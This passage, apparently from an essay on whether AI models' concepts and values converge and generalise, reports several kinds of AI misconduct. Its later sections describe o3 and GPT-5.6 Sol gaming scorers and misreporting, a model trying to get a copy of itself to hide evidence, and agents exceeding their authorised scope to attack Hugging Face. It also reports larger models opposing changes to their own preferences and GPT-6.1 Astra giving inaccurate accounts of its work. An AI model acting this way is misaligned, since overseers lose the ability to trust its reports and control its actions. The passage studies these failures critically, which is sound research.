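Any raw score below the threshold counts as zero. A score of 0.40 becomes 0.14 if the threshold is 0.30, and zero if the threshold is 0.40.

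They repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison on 204 pairs of image and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85, because chance affects that measure much less. But when they tested whether the distances between neighbours also matched across models, they found no agreement beyond chance.

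Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which things are near each other, but not on the overall layout. They present this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, and according to EPFL, the MIT researchers who proposed it responded constructively. Correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are consistent with a weak global trend, but these measures no longer give much support to the strong claim that networks are converging on one shared layout.

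Even the remaining convergence depends on how strictly researchers define agreement. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend with model capacity weakens as the measure requires closer agreement about distances, both among neighbours and overall. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers have no agreed account of what the models are converging to. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) discusses a finding from *Back into Plato's Cave* that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of inputs. This happens at least partly because the number of neighbours stays fixed. Among 1,000 photos, a dog's ten nearest neighbours might be any ten dogs. Among a million, they might all be dogs of the same breed in the same pose, and two models can agree about which photos show dogs without agreeing about breed and pose.

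Convergence between models does not show agreement with human concepts, let alone human values, because none of these scores compares a model with people. Models trained on similar data could converge on the same mistakes. Usama and Chang cite work by Zeyu Li and colleagues that identifies overlap in data and tasks as a cause of similar representations, which fits the convergent abstraction hypothesis. Huh and colleagues themselves expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately.

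### Agreement without shared reasoning

Usama and Chang conclude that models encode their input in similar ways but reason about it differently. They compared pairs of models on problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. Average CKA was higher on problems that most of the models got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). It was also much higher in the layers before a model's answer was settled (0.875) than in the layers after (0.274).

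The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The CKA scores are uncorrected and were computed on only about 200 problems per group, for models that usually have thousands of units per layer. Gröger and colleagues found the most inflation under these conditions. In Usama and Chang's own control, untrained models scored 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Untrained networks have no concepts, so their agreement must come from the models' shared design and the surface of the text.

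The difference between hard and easy problems is a little better supported, since neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard ones (0.645 against 0.584). But the difference was negligible for common sense and reversed for mathematics, where models were more alike on the problems they solved. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so successful models have to use similar ones. They thought of this explanation after seeing the result, and acknowledge that it needs separate testing. The drop after the decision is harder to interpret, because another analysis in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers.

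Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they encode. They fitted a probe to one model to predict whether its answer would be correct, and applied it to the others. It was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). Removing the information that the probe relied on changed 1.5% of the models' answers in one test and 5.5% in another. They take this to mean that models encode correctness without using it. However, a model doesn't need to represent whether it will get a sum right in order to do the sum, so we would expect a small effect even if the model used all its relevant concepts.

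### Concepts that grandmasters lacked

As systems become more capable than people, they may form concepts that people don't have. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that were new to people and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

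AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search that tries out sequences of moves. For a given position, the researchers compared the sequence it preferred with sequences it rejected. They then looked for a direction *v* in the network's activity such that

v · (activity in the preferred sequence) ≥ v · (activity in a rejected sequence)

at every step. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is the other way round. Many directions can satisfy this, so they chose the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to involve few units.

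Schut and colleagues kept a concept found this way only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed concepts that they could reconstruct at least as well from patterns in human games as from patterns in AlphaZero's games.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles on three or four of the remaining concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The number of puzzles in each round can be calculated from the published percentages and totals.

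| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where an enemy pawn could chase it away, and only then to the good one. The pawn's advance left a weakness near the enemy king, which allowed a queen sacrifice several moves later. The grandmaster later called the idea clever.

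The improvement from 13 correct answers to 24 is encouraging, but the fourth grandmaster gained only one puzzle. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The safest conclusion is that a system beyond human level had some usable concepts that top players lacked and could partly learn. The study can't show how many concepts people could not learn, because the researchers selected concepts that another learner could learn.

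The hopeful argument depends mainly on whether new concepts displace the old ones or add to them. Schut and colleagues didn't test this directly, but most of their evidence suggests addition. They found familiar concepts in AlphaZero, such as which pieces are on the board and the themes of standard strategy puzzles. When they strengthened the direction for a strategic theme, AlphaZero got better at puzzles on that theme, so it could still use the concept. The new concepts were also linked to familiar ones, such as controlling space and keeping the king safe.

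AlphaZero gave these concepts different priorities than human players do. Human players learn early to bring their king to safety, but AlphaZero was more willing to leave its king exposed if it gained something elsewhere. A concept can therefore survive in a stronger system but count for less in its decisions. In chess this is harmless, because the concept is only a means to winning. An assistant might likewise keep a good concept of consent but give it less weight as it finds more effective ways to finish its work.

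Chess is also an easy case because the board, the pieces and the definition of winning never change. AlphaZero never had to redefine its goal, as de Blanc's agent did when quantum physics replaced the theory in which its original goal made sense.

### Preferences that become more consistent

Evidence about values comes from asking models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders and repeated it to estimate how often the model chose each outcome.

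They then looked for a set of scores, called utilities, that would account for all the choices. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the model prefers *x* to *y* with probability

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If *x* has an average of 1, *y* has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. If no set of utilities predicts the choices well, the model has no consistent preferences to find.

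The utilities fitted the models' stated preferences better as the models' scores on a general knowledge test rose. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, also became rarer. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three options, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. A probe predicted the utilities from the models' internal activity more accurately in larger models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This last result matters most because it connects the stated preferences to answers given outside a forced choice, though those answers are still only statements.

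The answers may depend on wording. Mazeika and colleagues swapped the order of the options because framing affects both people and models, but this makes a model that always answers "A" seem indifferent between all outcomes. Larger models' preferences may therefore be firmer partly because these models understand the question better, rather than because they care more about the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues also note that GPT-4o may deny valuing people from some countries above others when asked directly, although its choices imply that it does.

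A second difficulty is knowing whose preferences these are. The researchers used one of the models to imitate more than 30 politicians and parties, and calculated utilities for them in the same way. A language model can evidently answer as somebody else, so consistent answers show that it can keep up a consistent character. Short questions can't show whether that character would govern the model's actions in a long programming job.

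The most widely alarming results also depend on a calculation that can exaggerate small differences. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted the utility of saving *N* people from a country with the curve

U(N) = a · ln N + b

If two countries have the same *a*, then one life in the first is worth exp[(b₁ − b₂)/a] lives in the second. If the gap between *b₁* and *b₂* is 0.23 and *a* is 1, one life is worth 1.3 lives. If *a* is 0.1, because the model's choices depend little on how many people are involved, the same gap makes one life worth ten. Yet with the variances above, a gap of 0.23 leads the model to choose the first country only 59% of the time when the numbers are equal. A ten-to-one rate might therefore reflect a strong preference between nationalities or a weak response to numbers, which are different faults.

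Other trends were mixed. Reassuringly, larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force. But they were also more opposed to future changes in their own preferences, which is a concern. Different models' utilities became more alike with scale, probably because the models learned from overlapping data. As with shared representations, shared values can still be wrong. Consistent values can be wrong too, as when a model always ranks its own wellbeing above a stranger's, which GPT-4o did for some people.

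Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's utilities by retraining it to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its political bias decreased in new scenarios as well.

### Systematic and erratic failure

A system with consistent values should fail in consistent ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times and separating two kinds of error:

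error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much individual results scatter around their average. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16, so its incoherence is 1. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of this measure suited to probabilities, and for programming tasks they compared which tests the code passed.

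Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. In all of them, incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Harder questions take longer, so this might only reflect difficulty. To check, they divided the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer answers were much more incoherent. Instructing a model to reason for longer, however, slightly reduced incoherence in most models. Long reasoning may therefore be more a sign that an attempt is going badly than a cause of erratic results.

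Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. For example, a small model with a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 4 has an incoherence of 33%. A larger model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2 has an incoherence of 67%, although both its bias and its variance are lower.

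The researchers found something similar when they trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that preferences become more consistent with scale, but the tasks were very different. Choosing between two short descriptions is more like answering an easy question, and larger models became more coherent on easy questions here too. A model could have stable preferences when asked about them and still act erratically over a hundred-step task.

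Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced systems will be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This goes further than their evidence because, as they acknowledge, their tasks had clear right answers and training had probably not rewarded the wrong thing to any important extent. Where training has rewarded the wrong thing, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve. Anthropic's reward-seeking model, which attacked other systems to get an answer key, is an example of this failure. Averaging several answers reduced variance in Hägele and colleagues' experiments, but it would not correct this bias.

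A systematic failure can also look erratic if it depends on circumstances that vary between runs. Suppose the hospital assistant deletes records whenever it believes nobody will notice, and this happens in 2% of test runs. If a deletion counts as 1 and the right result is 0, the squared bias is 0.0004 and the variance is 0.0196. The assistant follows the same rule every time, yet its incoherence is 98%.

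## Observations of deployed and pre-release systems

When an AI system does something its users or developers would object to, it may lack the relevant concept, or it may have the concept and act against it. A missing concept is a failure of stability, which might disappear in a better model. If the system has the concept and acts against it, the failure is in use or attachment, and improving the concept won't fix it.

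A single incident rarely shows why a system acted as it did. Suppose a programming assistant deletes a colleague's files while tidying a shared folder. The log would record the same deletion whether the assistant failed to recognise that the files belonged to someone else, recognised this but gave more weight to finishing the task, or could have said whose files they were if asked but did not use that information when deleting them.

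Researchers can ask the model afterwards whether its action was what the user wanted. A correct answer shows that the model has the relevant concept, but not that the concept was active when the model acted. The reasoning that a model writes down before acting is better evidence of whether the concept was active, though it may leave out what drove the action. Researchers can also repeat the task with different stakes. If the misconduct stops when it would hurt somebody, the concept has at least some influence on behaviour.

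### Cheating that the model could describe

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports all three kinds of evidence. METR is a research organisation that tests what advanced AI models can do. Most of the examples involve o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In one task, o3 had to write a very fast program, but the program it wrote found the answer that the scoring system had already calculated and returned that.

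When the researchers asked o3 whether this plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. They contrast o3 with an older agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. That agent had no general knowledge of what the game's objects stood for, so it couldn't have known it was cheating. For METR, OpenAI also checked a sample of o3's recorded reasoning and found plans to cheat in the flagged cases.

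Some cases were less clear. On some tasks, o3 consistently classified its cheating as what the user wanted, so part of the problem may be errors in identifying what users want. In other runs, o3 tried to read answer files that didn't exist. METR counted this as cheating, but acknowledged that the label is debatable.

The researchers then varied the instructions for one task, running o3 20 times with each version. Telling it not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference. When the instructions said the task would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, so higher stakes may have reduced the cheating a little but didn't stop it. The scenario was also somewhat contrived, and o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes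 were real.

METR suspects that training is the cause, because its tasks resemble the environments where models earn rewards for high scores more than the settings where they learn to follow people's wishes. Telling o3 not to cheat barely changed its behaviour. This points towards attachment, with o3's behaviour in these tasks tied to the score and not to what the user wanted. If o3 were instead using its concept of the user's intention in conversation but not when writing code, like the assistant that stopped using its concept of harm during long jobs, the instruction should have made it use the concept again.

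People who attempted the same tasks could earn more by scoring higher, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. This comparison makes people look slightly better than it should, because they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

### When cheating changes the measurement

A year later, cheating had become common enough to make one of METR's main measurements unreliable. The "50% time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes on half its attempts. METR estimates it from more than 100 programming tasks and normally counts an attempt that breaks the rules as a failure (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the result depended almost entirely on whether such attempts were counted as failures.

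| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures reliable. Someone who saw only the scores couldn't tell a much more capable model from one that was more willing to cheat.

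GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same software setup. METR counts any exploitation of a bug in the test as cheating, whatever the model understood, so the rate doesn't show whether the model knew it was cheating. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR are more informative because they include attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. Concealment requires some idea of what others would object to, so the model had at least a concept of disapproval.

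METR found it partly reassuring that this behaviour was so open, since it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A sudden drop in visible misconduct in later models would be harder to interpret, because those models might have improved or learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

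### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

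AI systems classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 wanted access to the scorer (the program that would mark their work) or information about it, 89 hoped to find solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30.

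A mistake by the agents makes this motive easier to interpret. They had already found a way to produce the answers their tasks required without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the answers in the intended way, so they looked for ways to make it appear that they had. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed immediately.

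Normally, an agent that solves a task as intended also gets the right answer and satisfies the judge. Here the three diverged, much as in a test for anchoring, and the agents did what they believed would satisfy the judge. To fake an intended solution, an agent needs a fairly good concept of what was intended. These agents used that concept to predict the judge's verdict, but it did not govern their behaviour.

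The agents' recorded reasoning supports this interpretation. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often described their actions as unintended, and found none that concluded the attack was part of the task. One agent noted that the user had authorised work only on the target server. Another recognised that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

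Ethical concepts occasionally changed what the agents did. One agent judged the attack malicious and refused to join. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and asked the other agents for their consent. One of them vetoed the email as unwanted and manipulative, and the third agent dropped the idea. The veto was a sensible judgement about an unfamiliar case, but the agent that made it had probably joined the attack itself.

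The agents also applied the idea of fairness, mostly to one another and rarely to the company they were attacking. One reasoned that keeping a discovery to itself might be unfair to agents with their own tasks and deadlines. Others gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn something, which shows that they weren't simply maximising their own scores. They extended the concept of fairness to a group that they had probably never seen described in training.

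A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Some raised their concerns with the other agents, as if the group were a suitable authority.

Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the transcripts, though they describe these systems as often unreliable, and they had no time to check the motive classifications in detail. The 700 attackers also amount to far fewer than 700 independent observations, because many were copies of the same models and they read one another's messages. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task, so the proportions can't be applied to the models' behaviour in general.

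### What the developers report

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation or on reporting its work to users.

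Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the decision involved a trade-off between more persistence and less unauthorised behaviour. The new model was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Training it to keep going may have weakened its tendency to act only with permission, which would be a failure of the persistence link. Jain's public remarks don't show whether the model misjudged what it was allowed to do or knew it lacked permission and carried on. A false account of its work could likewise be an error or a deception.

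How well aligned the earlier GPT-6 Astra appears depends on the choice of tests. OpenAI described it as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. But Mint reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in a simulation. Both findings can be correct, since a model may respect its limits in most tests and break them more often in one setting.

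OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). In OpenAI's own safety results, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good results harder to trust.

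In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low" for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. In September, when it assessed Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Such a rating reflects the company's confidence in its evidence, so it can worsen when the company learns something new, even if the models haven't changed.

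Apart from the UK AI Security Institute's finding, these assessments come from the developers themselves, who choose the tests, decide what counts as good enough, and have products to sell. OpenAI's decision to hold back a finished model is more convincing than a favourable rating because it costs the company money, but it shows only that OpenAI found a problem serious enough to act on, not what caused it.

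### Values in ordinary conversations

People notice incidents because something went wrong, so incidents are weak evidence of how often models behave well. Even with o3, METR detected cheating in only 0.7% of runs on one of its two main sets of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on the other set, perhaps because o3 could read the scoring program there or because the tasks were harder.

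*Values in the Wild*, which Anthropic published in 2025, examined the values Claude expresses in everyday use. The researchers took 700,000 anonymised conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for some judgement rather than just facts. They then used Claude itself to identify the values in its replies, and it found 3,307. These varied with the subject. Claude tended to emphasise healthy boundaries and mutual respect when people asked about relationships, and historical accuracy when they asked about disputed events. A few clusters of replies expressed values such as dominance and amorality, probably because users had deliberately bypassed the model's safeguards.

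This supports the hopeful argument to some extent. People bring more kinds of personal problems to these conversations than anyone could have trained the model on. If its concepts of respect or consent worked only on the training examples, we would expect far more strange advice than users seem to encounter.

But the study records which values Claude expressed, not whether it applied them correctly. A reply can recommend respect for boundaries and still misjudge whose boundaries matter. Claude also classified the replies, so it could have overlooked its own mistakes or described its replies too favourably. Training for helpful, harmless replies most closely resembles conversations like these, whereas o3 and the agents that attacked Hugging Face misbehaved during long technical tasks.

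A sample this large can reveal rare faults. If a fault never appeared in 308,210 independent conversations, its true rate would probably be below about 1 in 100,000. However, that limit applies only to similar conversations and to faults that the classifier can recognise. For example, a man might ask whether it's fair for his carer to control his bank account, and the assistant might reassure him when it should have asked more questions. He may leave satisfied, and the classifier may record the reply as an example of trust and family harmony.
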